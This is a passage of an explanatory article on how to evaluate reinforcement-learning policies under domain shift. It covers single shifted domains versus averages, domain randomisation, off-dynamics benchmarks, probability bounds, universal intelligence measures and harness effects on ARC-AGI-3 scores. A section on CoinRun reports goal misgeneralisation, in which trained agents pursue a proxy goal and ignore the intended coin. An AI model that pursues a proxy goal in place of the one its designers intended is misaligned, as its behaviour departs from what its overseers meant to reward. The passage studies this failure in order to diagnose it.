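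The first group also scored higher without noise, but only by 82 points (3,678.8 to 3,596.5), well within the spread. Each strength of motor noise counts as a single domain, so the disagreement between the noisy and noise-free tests does not involve an average over domains.

Zhao and colleagues then calculated, for each task and type of variation, the correlation between training return and test area over seven variants of PPO. Most of the 20 correlations were negative, and the researchers warned that choosing by training return would often pick the least robust algorithm. But only three of the correlations are distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level, which with seven points requires a value beyond about ±0.75. These are Walker2d with noisy observations (−0.760) and HalfCheetah with noisy observations (−0.946) and noisy actions (−0.843). None of the correlations for domain shift reaches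 the threshold; they range from −0.630 for the single pendulum to +0.324 for the double pendulum.

The negative correlations also can't show that a single-domain test and an average disagree, because training return is a poor stand-in even for the testing return in the training domain. The default-trained Walker2d policies had a training return of 3,128.6, but about 3,700 when Zhao and colleagues tested them in the same noise-free domain, probably because policies act more randomly during training to explore.

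### Training methods on default, random and extreme domains

Packer and colleagues trained agents on the deterministic, random and extreme versions of six tasks and tested each agent on all three versions, giving nine pairings for every task and method. In three of these pairings, policies trained in the default domain (the deterministic version) are tested in that domain, on the random distribution and on the extreme distribution. Comparing these three results would set a test in one domain against two averages for the same policies, but that one domain is where the policies were trained, so it is not shifted.

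The published tables, in both the main text and the supplement, combine the pairings differently. "Default" means training and testing on the deterministic version, and "interpolation" means both on the random version. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean

extrapolation = (DR × DE × RE)^(1/3),

where the first letter of each pair is the training version and the second the test version. Packer and colleagues also chose the training settings separately for each version, by success on that version. Since the columns describe different policies, these tables can show whether two methods change places, but not whether two trained policies do.

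Two of the methods do change places. A2C is a standard algorithm that trains a policy alongside a network that estimates future reward. EPOpt-PPO adds to PPO a step that learns only from the episodes with the lowest returns. With feed-forward networks, which have no memory of earlier steps, their success rates over the six tasks were:

| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
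| EPOpt-PPO | 85.40% ± 8.05 | 85.15% ± 6.59 | 59.26% ± 5.81 |
| A2C | 78.14% ± 6.07 | 76.63% ± 1.48 | 63.72% ± 2.08 |

EPOpt-PPO leads by 8.5 points on interpolation, which is more than the spread over five runs. A2C leads by 4.5 points on extrapolation, which is within the spread, so only the interpolation half of the reversal is well supported. Both columns contain averages over many domains, so the disagreement is between test distributions rather than between the two measures.

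The geometric mean, which is not an expected return, also penalises complete failure heavily. Success rates of 90%, 60% and 40% in three pairings have an ordinary mean of 63.3% and a geometric mean of 60%. If the method failed completely in the last pairing, the ordinary mean would fall to 50% and the geometric mean to zero.

#### MountainCar

The supplement contains a clearer reversal. On MountainCar, Packer and colleagues trained A2C with feed-forward networks and with recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier observations. In the default domain, the recurrent version succeeded in 95.88% ± 4.10 of episodes and the feed-forward version in 79.78% ± 11.38. On interpolation, the feed-forward version did better, with 84.10% ± 1.25 against 74.84% ± 6.82. Both differences exceed the spread. On extrapolation, the two versions were almost equal, at 89.77% and 89.72%. However, six tasks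 and ten combinations of method and network allow many comparisons, so a few reversals are likely to appear by chance.

Those extrapolation scores are higher than either version's interpolation score, so the "extreme" domains seem to have been easier for these agents than the "random" ones. Packer and colleagues suspected that the extreme version contained many light cars with powerful engines, which reach the hilltop quickly. The parameter ranges support their suspicion about the engines. The default force is 0.001, and the extreme version draws force from 0.0001–0.0005 or 0.005–0.01. The upper interval is more than twelve times as long as the lower one, so sampling uniformly from both would give about 93% of the cars at least five times the default force.

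Packer and colleagues trained A2C policies only in the default domain, then plotted heatmaps of their returns across the random and extreme ranges. On MountainCar, returns were higher in the extreme regions, while on Pendulum they were lower. So a domain further from the training values isn't necessarily a harder test. Testing only on a MountainCar domain with a very strong engine, for example, would make almost any policy look robust.

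#### A change of gait

Videos of HalfCheetah suggest why the ranking of methods might change when the domains vary. Agents trained in the default domain ran with a fairly flat posture. Those trained on the random and extreme versions leaned forward and could recover after falling on their faces. Training in the harder settings also led to shorter, stiffer strides, which made the agents slower but less likely to fall. The slower gait is mostly a disadvantage in the default domain, where Packer and colleagues filmed all of these agents, but it helps when the robot's power or density changes. This is their interpretation of the videos, and they did not measure how much the gait lowers or raises return.

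### Wider training ranges and newer algorithms

PPO and A2C both date from before 2018, and later algorithms might respond differently to varied domains. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, compared PPO with SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 simulated control tasks. SAC reuses stored experience and rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied, and TD-MPC2 learns a model of the environment and plans with it. The researchers trained each algorithm without domain randomisation and at four levels of it, from "narrow" to "extensive". The randomisation varied body mass, joint damping, motor strength, friction and limb length. Body mass, for example, ranged from 0.85 to 1.15 times its normal value at the narrow level and from 0.50 to 1.80 times at the extensive level.

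The tests used two sets of 15 domains, drawn once and kept the same for every policy. The "nominal-centred" set stays within the narrow training range. The "shifted" set takes its values from just outside that range, with masses of 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30. Each policy ran for ten episodes in each domain, and a box plot shows the 15 resulting returns.

No algorithm consistently gained more than the others from domain randomisation, and wider randomisation was not reliably better. In the nominal-centred tests, narrow randomisation often improved on default training, but widening it further could undo the gain. The two widest levels included all the values in the shifted set, but they did not consistently beat the narrower levels on that set. On a task where a robot finger spins an object, narrow randomisation did well on the shifted set, even though those domains lay outside its training range.

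Hamed and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A wider range exposes the policy to more kinds of domain, but makes learning harder and leaves less experience of each kind. If the simulator draws the five parameters independently and uniformly, all five values fall in the shifted ranges in only about 3% of training domains at the broad level and about 0.2% at the extensive level. The policy would therefore seldom have trained on domains like the test ones, even though they lie within its training ranges.

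The box plots show how far each policy's returns vary across 15 single domains, which an average would hide. But they mark the median and quartiles instead of the mean, and they do not identify the domain behind each return, so a reader can't tell whether two policies swap ranks in a particular domain. Hamed and colleagues also tested only the best training run for each setting, so the width of a box reflects differences between domains and not between seeds. Without results from several seeds, we can't tell which of the reversals between training levels would recur if the policies were retrained.

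## When is a score on one shifted domain the right measure?

The Hopper results showed that the choice of test domain can change which policy scores best. Sometimes the application determines the domain. A company about to install one robot at one site needs the policy's return at that site, which is η_Θ with Θ set to the site's friction, payload and so on. An average over sites where the robot will never work could rank a worse policy first.

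### A known target

Research on off-dynamics reinforcement learning starts from this situation. A source domain, usually a simulator, supplies plenty of training data, while data are scarce in the target domain, where the policy will have to work. The two domains have the same states, actions and rewards, and differ only in their transition probabilities. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024) built *ODRL*, a benchmark of such pairs. For four walking robots, they multiplied friction or gravity by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5, restricted the movement of certain joints, or changed the size of body parts. They also altered the layout of mazes and stiffened or shortened the fingers of a robot hand. The benchmark has 122 target domains in all.

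The score is the return in the target domain only, often rescaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. In the main comparison, each algorithm trained for a million steps in the source domain and 100,000 in the target, so the score measures how well an algorithm uses a little data from a known target. This is not a zero-shot test, and a policy without training in the target might do much worse.

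Lyu and colleagues also plotted source and target returns for two tasks. On an Ant task with altered friction, the algorithm VGDF did well in the target but poorly in the source, while two others, DARC and SAC_IW, learned policies that did fairly well in the source but mostly poorly in the target. Two tasks can't show how often this happens, but they do show that choosing a policy by its source return is risky.

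No algorithm in the benchmark did best on every kind of shift. PAR, for example, did best on the walking robots but failed in the mazes and with the robot hand. An engineer working on a robot hand should therefore look at the hand results rather than a ranking averaged over the whole benchmark.

All this assumes that the engineer knows the target. ODRL's targets are simulators with settings that the researchers chose, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that a real site may combine several kinds of shift. If an engineer measures the floor's friction wrongly and builds a simulator from that measurement, thousands of rollouts will give a precise score for the wrong domain.

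### Changing one factor

A single shifted domain can also help a tester find out why a policy fails. If the tester changes the robot's mass, the floor and the camera all at once, they can't tell from a low return which change caused it. Changing only one factor from the training setup makes the cause much clearer.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach on CoinRun. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that had learned to pursue the coin and one that had learned only to go right would have behaved identically and earned the same return.

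For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable place in each level and changed nothing else. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new domain but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They contrast it with a failure of capability, where the agent dies or gets stuck.

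The test return alone would not have shown this. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar experiment, with the same amount of training, in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. That figure does not show that the agent was usually after the coin, because a baseline agent got it in 55.50% of levels. An agent that runs to the right often bumps into the coin on the way. The researchers thought that the remaining 3.63 points might reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and they saw it carry on to the right past coins it had missed. In Langosco and colleagues' own experiment, agents missed the coin slightly less often than a policy that could not see it, so the coin may have had a small influence on them.

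#### One domain with many levels

In the moved-coin test, the one shifted domain is the whole altered generator, and each episode took place in a different level. The diagnosis requires only that the training and test generators differ in a single rule. The variety of levels helps, because it rules out the possibility that a peculiarity of one level made the agents miss the coin.

#### Ruling out other explanations

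Moving the coin does not show whether the agents learned to go right or to go to the wall at the end of the level, next to which the coin always stood in training. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so the policy and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin.

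Results from changing the training levels support the same diagnosis. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents went for it far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. With either change, getting the coin no longer always requires the same behaviour as going right.

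Sometimes the training domain does not determine which behaviour is right in the test. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting trials in which it had to cross the line to get there. This result is bad if the tester rewards lines and good if the tester rewards yellow objects, so the score depends on which reward the tester chose after training.

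Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to tell the two kinds of failure apart without watching videos. They compare how probable the agent's path is under a mixture of goal-seeking policies and under a mixture of policies with no goal. They tried this on paths they had constructed in a small grid. Giving the two mixtures equal prior probability, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a path to the wrong place came from a goal-seeking policy, and a 0.07 probability that an aimless path did. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

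### Disproving a general claim

A claim of general robustness can be written as

η_Θ(π) ≥ c for every domain Θ in some set,

where c is the return that counts as good enough. One domain in the set with a return below c disproves the claim. One domain with a return above c shows only that the policy is good enough there.

An agent can, for example, have a near-optimal policy for all of Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun levels, and so seem to have mastered the game, yet fail when the level generator is changed to move the coin. That one change is enough to disprove the idea that success on unseen levels means success whenever the coin is reachable.

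A low score refutes a claim only under certain conditions. The domain must belong to the set in the claim. For example, a robot that falls over when gravity is five times stronger does not disprove a claim about factories on Earth. Some policy must be able to reach c in that domain, or the low score does not show a flaw in the policy under test. The tester also needs enough rollouts to be confident that the true return is below c. If the claim is about a training method, one failed policy may be the result of an unlucky training seed. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour across several seeds.

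Claims about an average are harder to disprove in this way. Suppose no policy can return more than M in any domain, and the policy under test returns r in a domain that has probability q. Its expected testing return is then at most

(1 − q) × M + q × r.

If M is 1,000 and the policy gets a return of zero in a domain that has probability 0.1, its average return can be no higher than 900. This rules out an average of 950 but not one of 850.

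### How the choice of domain affects the verdict

When the target domain is unknown, somebody has to decide what to change and by how much. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) studied how much this decision can matter by comparing an ordinary agent with a "robust" one on nine simulated control tasks. Both agents acted only in one training domain, the nominal domain. To update its estimate of future reward, the ordinary agent used the next state the simulator produced. The robust agent computed the next state under three settings of a parameter, such as pole length, and used the lowest of the three resulting estimates. The robust agent did better on all nine tasks when both were tested on three other settings of the parameter.

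In these tests, the nominal domain was always the smallest of the three training settings, and the test settings were mostly larger. In Cartpole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the nominal pole was 0.5 metres long and the test poles were at least 2 metres. Mankowitz and colleagues say they chose the smallest setting to highlight how well robust policies cope with large changes. When they made the middle or largest setting the nominal one, the ordinary agent improved as its training domain got closer to the test domains. In Cartpole, it then performed about as well as the robust agent. In the pendulum swing-up task, the test values (1.5 to 1.7) were still well above the middle training value (1.1), and the robust agent still did much better.

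The robust agent did at least as well as the ordinary one in every version, but moving the nominal domain changed the practical conclusion. A reader would think robust training makes a big difference after seeing only the first Cartpole test, but might think it isn't worth the trouble after seeing only the later ones.

The kind of shift can matter as much as its size. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) sorts shifts by which part of the interaction changes: the starting state, how the agent observes the state, how hardware or software carries out the policy, the transition probabilities or the reward. The paper applies this scheme to published results from RL-ViGen, a benchmark for policies that learn from camera images. The table gives success rates for three of the methods on tasks with a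 robot hand, under the harder version of each change. The last row gives simple means of the three rates.

| Change at test time | PIE-G | SGQN | VRL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colours of objects and background | 60% | 32% | 0% |
| Moving background and light | 56% | 32% | 1.2% |
| Camera position and angle | 16% | 51% | 22% |
| Equal-weight average | 44% | 38% | 8% |

PIE-G clearly leads when colours or backgrounds change and has the highest average, but it comes last of the three methods when the camera moves. Choosing by the average would therefore give a different method from choosing by a camera test. If the two other changes share the remaining weight equally, SGQN overtakes PIE-G once camera changes make up more than about 43% of the test. The published table has no standard deviations, and the "hard" settings may not be equally hard for each kind of change, so the exact crossover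 is weaker evidence than the 35-point gap under camera changes.

VRL3 had a success rate of about 90% at the end of training. With the easier version of the camera change, it still succeeded in 61% of trials, so a tester who tried only that change might have called it fairly robust. With the easier version of the colour change, it never succeeded. Wibowo and colleagues conclude that researchers should limit claims of robustness to the changes they have tested. Their categories don't fully settle which changes to test, because the categories depend on what counts as part of the state. In their scheme, a new table texture changes the starting state and a new camera angle changes the observation, although both change the image the policy receives.

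#### Tuning to a published test

Once researchers know the test domain, they can adapt their training to it. Mankowitz and colleagues did this openly in a pendulum experiment and showed how well it can work. Their robust agent originally trained with the values 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. When they changed the last value to 1.3, 1.4 or 2.0, the agent's return rose as that value approached the test range of 1.5 to 1.7. In Cartpole, with test poles of 2.0 to 2.3 metres, the return was near its maximum when the longest training pole was close to those lengths and dropped when that pole was 3.5 metres.

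Tailoring a method to one domain is sensible engineering if that domain is the known target, but if the domain is supposed to represent others, it is what Whiteson and colleagues called evaluation overfitting. Lyu and colleagues complain of a related problem in off-dynamics research, where researchers often test new methods in environments they built themselves. A method that outperforms others in such an environment may not do so in environments built by other researchers.

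Tuning can also happen without any change to the training domains. Suppose a researcher trains ten versions of a policy with the same true return and measures each with a standard error of 100 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores will be about 154 points too high on average. More rollouts would reduce this overestimate. But if the versions differ in their true returns, the researcher may select one that does well in the test domain and badly elsewhere, and more rollouts in the test domain would not reveal this.

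### When training elsewhere gives a better score

An agent trained in one domain can score higher in a shifted domain than an agent trained there. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) reports such cases, so a low score in a shifted domain is not necessarily caused by having trained elsewhere. The study rebuilt simple versions of the Atari games PacMan, Pong and Breakout, and created 60 variants of them. In the noisy variants, the program adds a small random number to the probability of each transition, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. PacMan or a ghost can then occasionally jump to places that it could not normally reach.

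The researchers compared two agents in each noisy game, one trained in that game and the other in the noise-free version. They mostly used Q-learning and SARSA, older algorithms that store a separate value for every action in every state, and averaged the results of 500 agents, each trained for 1,000 episodes. In several of the noisy games, the agents trained without noise scored higher, although we would expect the agents trained in the test domain to win.

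The program draws new noise before each game, so the noisy version is arguably a distribution of domains, and training in it is a form of domain randomisation. The result then resembles Vinitsky and colleagues' grid test of HalfCheetah, in which default training beat domain randomisation. But Bono and colleagues found the same effect with fixed changes to the rules. Agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts.

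As with HalfCheetah, training under the test conditions failed to find the best policy for them. This does not mean that the noise-free game contains better information about the noisy one. To look for an explanation, Bono and colleagues compared the combinations of state and action that each agent had tried. Noise-free training tended to do as well or better when the two agents had tried nearly the same combinations, while training in the test domain tended to do better when they had tried different ones.

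The evidence for this explanation is not entirely consistent. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.43 in PacMan between the difference in exploration and the noise-free agents' lead. By their definitions, a positive correlation means the noise-free agents did better when exploration differed more, which is the opposite of their conclusion. They may have reversed a sign. They caution that they tested only Atari games and that the effect may not extend to deep reinforcement learning, although a smaller check with DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, gave similar results.

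The effect complicates the generalisation gap. Let S be the training domain and T the test domain, and let π_S and π_T be policies trained in each by the same algorithm. The drop in return when π_S moves from S to T has two parts:

η_S(π_S) − η_T(π_S) = [η_S(π_S) − η_T(π_T)] + [η_T(π_T) − η_T(π_S)]

The first bracket measures how much lower the return is for a policy trained and tested in T than for one trained and tested in S. The second measures how much return π_S loses in T by having trained in S instead of T. Suppose π_S returns 900 in S and 600 in T, and π_T returns 550 in T. The first bracket is 350 and the second is −50, so the 300-point drop in π_S's return occurs because T is a harder domain, not because π_S trained in S, which was an advantage.

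Either part can be negative. Among the results that Wibowo and colleagues collected, a driving policy trained with a method called SVEA returned 98 after a mild change of weather and lighting, compared with roughly 90 at the end of training. They estimated the 90 from a published graph, so the true difference may be smaller. In another case, when tested without noise, HalfCheetah policies trained with noisy rewards returned 6,812, while those trained without noise returned 5,751.

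To measure how much return a policy loses by training in a different domain, a tester therefore needs to compare it with a policy trained in the test domain, ideally with the same algorithm and the same amount of training. In the CoinRun experiment, the agents trained with some randomly placed coins nearly serve this purpose. They went for the moved coin much more often, so the other agents' low scores can't be due only to harder levels. A company with one robot and one site doesn't need this comparison. It should install whichever policy earns the higher return at the site, even if that policy was trained in the noise-free simulator.

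## When is an average over test domains the right measure, and what does its distribution stand for?

A company that installs one robot at one known site needs only the return at that site, but a company with a robot at each of a thousand sites needs an average, because its total return is the sum across sites. Suppose 90% of the sites have dry floors and 10% have wet ones. Policy A returns 1,000 on a dry floor and zero on a wet one, while policy B returns 850 on both. The expected testing return is 900 for A and 850 for B, so the expected totals are 900,000 and 850,000. If the floor at each site is an independent draw, the standard deviation of A's total is about 9,500, so A is almost certain to have the higher total.

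In this example, p is how often each kind of floor occurs. Now suppose a space agency is landing a single spacecraft on an unvisited moon. Its scientists think the ground has a 90% chance of being firm and a 10% chance of being loose. With the same returns as before, the formula again gives 900 for A and 850 for B. But policy A will earn either 1,000 or zero, and no other spacecraft will make up for a zero. Here p is how likely the spacecraft is to find each surface.

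An average can still be the right measure for a single mission, but the argument for it is different. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if to maximise the expected value of some numerical scale of outcomes, which may differ from the simulator's reward. If a score of 850 meant that most of the mission's scientific questions would be answered, the agency might value it at 95% of a score of 1,000, and value a score of zero at nothing. Counting a score of 1,000 as 1, A's expected value is then 0.90 and B's is 0.95, so the agency should choose B. The fleet's owner doesn't need to work out such a scale, because A's total is almost sure to be higher and anyone who prefers a higher total will choose A.

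A large fleet doesn't guarantee that good and bad outcomes cancel. If all thousand robots have the same new tyre, and there is a 10% chance that it slips on every floor in cold weather, they will all succeed or all fail in winter. Cancellation depends on the number of independent draws, and the tyre counts as one draw for the whole fleet.

Both readings can apply at once. In the payload example, A was the better choice if 30% of loads were heavy, and B if 40% were. An engineer who thinks both figures equally likely can use 35%, because expected return is linear in the probabilities. A then leads by about 6 points. But a fleet that carries thousands of loads averages over the loads, not over the two possible shares of heavy ones. The true share is either 30% or 40%, so A will either lead by about 38 points or trail by 25.

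The two cases also differ in the evidence for p. An owner can check a claimed frequency against delivery records, but a single landing can't show that "90% firm" was a bad estimate, even if the surface turns out not to be firm.

### Where test distributions come from

The weights in an average over test domains are best based on counts of how often each domain occurs. Kirk and colleagues suggest using contextual decision processes for medical treatment, where each patient is a context, and for driving, where the contexts include the weather, the time of day and the road surface. A hospital or a car maker could weight these contexts by how often they appear in its own records. But records cover only past conditions, so a car maker expanding from Arizona to Norway would have almost no data on icy roads. Records may also miss rare but severe conditions.

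Researchers who work in simulators usually set a range by hand, such as 0.7 to 1.3 times the default mass, and often sample from it uniformly. What counts as uniform depends on the scale. If motor strength varies uniformly from 0.5 to 2 times normal, a third of the motors are weaker than normal. If its logarithm varies uniformly, which treats halving and doubling as equal changes, half of them are. A policy that returns 400 with a weaker-than-normal motor and 1,000 otherwise would average 800 in the first case and 700 in the second. Zhao and colleagues' area-under-curve score combines several hand-set spreads, so it doesn't remove this problem.

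Level generators are a third source of the distribution. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues list, 21 use procedural generation, in which a random seed determines many features of a level at once. In Procgen, a suite of such games that includes CoinRun, the standard procedure is to train on 200 levels and test on the full distribution, with every seed equally likely. Kinds of level can still differ in probability, because the generator's code determines how often each kind appears. For example, pits may appear in one level out of five because a programmer chose that number. Nobody will deploy the policy in these levels, so p is part of the benchmark's definition rather than a description of how often a domain occurs or how likely it is.

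The same is usually true of hand-made test suites that weight each item equally, such as Vinitsky and colleagues' eight Hopper domains. Kirk and colleagues warn that an algorithm may overfit a single test context, so an arbitrary distribution can still be better than a single domain when the aim is a method that works widely. The average then measures how widely the method works, but it doesn't predict the returns any user would get.

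### How the test domains relate to the training domains

Kirk and colleagues classify tests by the relation between training and test contexts. In the simplest kind, both sets come from the same distribution, as in Procgen. If the generator takes only a seed, the researcher's only real choice is how many levels to train on: one, a small set, or all except a few kept for testing. Training on all but a few levels does little more than check that the policy hasn't memorised them. Even so, they think it should be the standard test throughout reinforcement learning, because it is closer to real use than testing in the training environment.

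A researcher who can set the parameters directly has more options. In Kirk and colleagues' example, some training domains have friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and the others have gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1, so friction and gravity are never both below 1 during training.

| Kind of test | Friction | Gravity | Relation to training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
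| Interpolation | 0.5 | 1 | This combination occurred |
| Recombination | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both values occurred, but never together |
| Extrapolation | 0.2 | 0.5 | Friction is below the training range |
| Extrapolation | 1.1 | 1.5 | Both values are above the training range |

They call recombination "combinatorial interpolation", but they also define that term as testing inside the convex hull of the training set, the smallest shape without dents that contains every training domain. The definitions conflict in this example because the point (0.5, 0.5) recombines training values but lies outside the hull, which is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5). A paper that reports "interpolation" results therefore needs to list the parameter values.

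Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation to be easiest for factors with a natural order, such as friction, and extrapolation to a new category, such as an unseen game mode, to be hardest. They see no reason for a standard policy to handle entirely unseen values correctly without prior knowledge or some way to adapt. This ranking is only a rough guide, as the easy "extreme" domains in Packer and colleagues' MountainCar tests showed. It also doesn't determine how much weight each kind of test should get.

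In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) try to extrapolate from a single training context. They use the equations of motion to calculate what would have happened in nearby contexts. Suppose a cart of mass 1 gains 0.1 metres per second in one time step. The gain is inversely proportional to mass, so near a mass of 1 it falls by about 0.01 for each extra 0.1 of mass. For a mass of 1.1, the program would calculate a gain of 0.09 and add this step to the training data without simulating that cart. The true gain is 0.0909. For a mass of 1.5, it would calculate 0.05, but the true gain is 0.067.

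Chapman and colleagues prove that, for deterministic tasks with smooth enough equations and a low enough discount factor, the error in a policy's estimated future reward grows no faster than the square of the distance from the training context. Their method requires the policy to observe the context, so it wouldn't work for a robot that can't measure its own weight.

They aim for a policy whose return is within a small amount ε of the best possible in every test context, rather than for a high average. The only thing that then matters about the test distribution is which contexts it includes. Such a policy is also within ε of the best average return, whatever weights a tester gives those contexts.

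### How far a wrong distribution can shift the average

Often a tester has a distribution q and suspects that the true one, p, is a little different. If returns always lie between 0 and R, the error has a limit:

|η_p(π) − η_q(π)| ≤ R × d(p, q), where d(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(Θ) − q(Θ)|

The total variation distance, d, is the share of probability that has to move between domains to turn q into p. In the worst case, all of it moves from domains where the policy returns zero to domains where it returns R, or the reverse, which changes the average by R × d.

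In the payload example, the first engineer gives light, default and heavy loads probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, and the second gives them 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. Half the sum of the absolute differences is ½ × (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10) = 0.1, so with R = 1,000 their averages for any policy can differ by at most 100 points. They differ by 72.5 points for policy A and 10 for policy B.

A tester who knows the return in each domain can replace R with the policy's own range. A's returns run from 200 to 950, so an error of 0.1 in the distribution can change its average by at most 75. B's run from 600 to 700, so its limit is 10. To check whether the error could change the ranking, the tester should apply the same reasoning to the difference between the policies. A's lead over B varies from 250 with light loads to −400 with heavy ones, a range of 650, so the average lead can change by up to 65. The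 first engineer's lead of 37.5 for A is too small to guarantee that A stays ahead. Without the separate returns, the limit on the change in the lead would be 200, because the two averages could each shift by 100 in opposite directions.

If p and q have no domain in common, d is 1 and the limit is R, which the tester already knew, so the bound doesn't help with extrapolation. It can also be useless when the test domains are close to the real ones. For example, a test at masses of exactly 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 has a distance of 1 from any continuous distribution of masses, because a continuous distribution gives those three values a probability of zero.

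Another bound takes closeness into account, but it requires the return to change gradually. Suppose the return changes by at most 50 points per 0.1 of mass. If turning q into p means moving probability by an average of 0.05 in mass, the two averages differ by at most 25 points. A robot that walks well up to a certain mass and falls over beyond it violates this condition, and a tester may not discover the threshold without testing near it.

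### An average over every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid choosing particular domains by including all of them. Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V_μ(π)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program can generate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V_μ(π) is the policy's expected total reward in μ, so it is a testing return on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. The weights need not add up to one, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

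Legg and Hutter based these weights on Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, not on data about where agents work. Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

The length of a program also depends on the computer that runs it. The theory uses a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another reference machine changes K by no more than a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. This constant is harmless for many purposes, but here 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of about 10^30.

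Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that any computable policy, even one that repeats a single action forever, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. They construct a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy and never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. On a machine where this world has a very short program, it dominates the sum. Requiring a "natural" reference machine would not settle the choice, because no agreed definition of one exists. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, choosing p therefore becomes a matter of choosing the machine.

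### Hidden games

The current benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is also meant to measure general ability, but it uses a small set of hand-made environments. The ARC Prize Foundation built it from turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The official score is an average over games that the foundation has not published.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that when the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the score for each level was the square of (human actions / AI actions), capped at 1, with more weight on later levels. An AI system that took 20 actions on a level where the human reference was 10 would score 25%. The article also gives a good reason for hiding the games. With a harness (the software that connects a model to the game) built by hand for a known game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1%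 on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

The distribution of games in ARC-AGI-3 doesn't represent any job. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, acknowledges that the games have deterministic rules and fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. Another set of games can also produce a different result. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, almost four times the previous record. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, it statistically tied with two other models, and its improvement over the earlier Opus 4.8 was much smaller. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on one puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on.

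An average over games also depends on the conditions that stay fixed from game to game. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter at a different effort setting.

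ARC Prize tested two agents on one distribution if the harness counts as part of the agent, as a policy's memory does, or one agent on two distributions if the harness counts as part of the test conditions. The mean of the two scores at maximum effort, about 81%, would be useful only to someone who planned to use each harness half the time.

Comparisons between models are only fair if the harness is the same or the reader knows how it differs. A widely quoted comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI got 38.3% from Sol with its own harness, which would put it ahead of Opus 5. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to retaining the model's reasoning and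 condensing old context. The title describes a tripling, but 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8, so the two figures may also come from different sets of games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted that companies may use different general-purpose settings if they report the settings and the cost clearly.

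Later models may even swap ranks. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with entries up to 20 November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% but does not name the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Fable 5.2 on the Standard harness. Faisal's piece is a short news article, so the reversal is less certain than the gap between Astra's two scores.

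### Letting readers choose the weights

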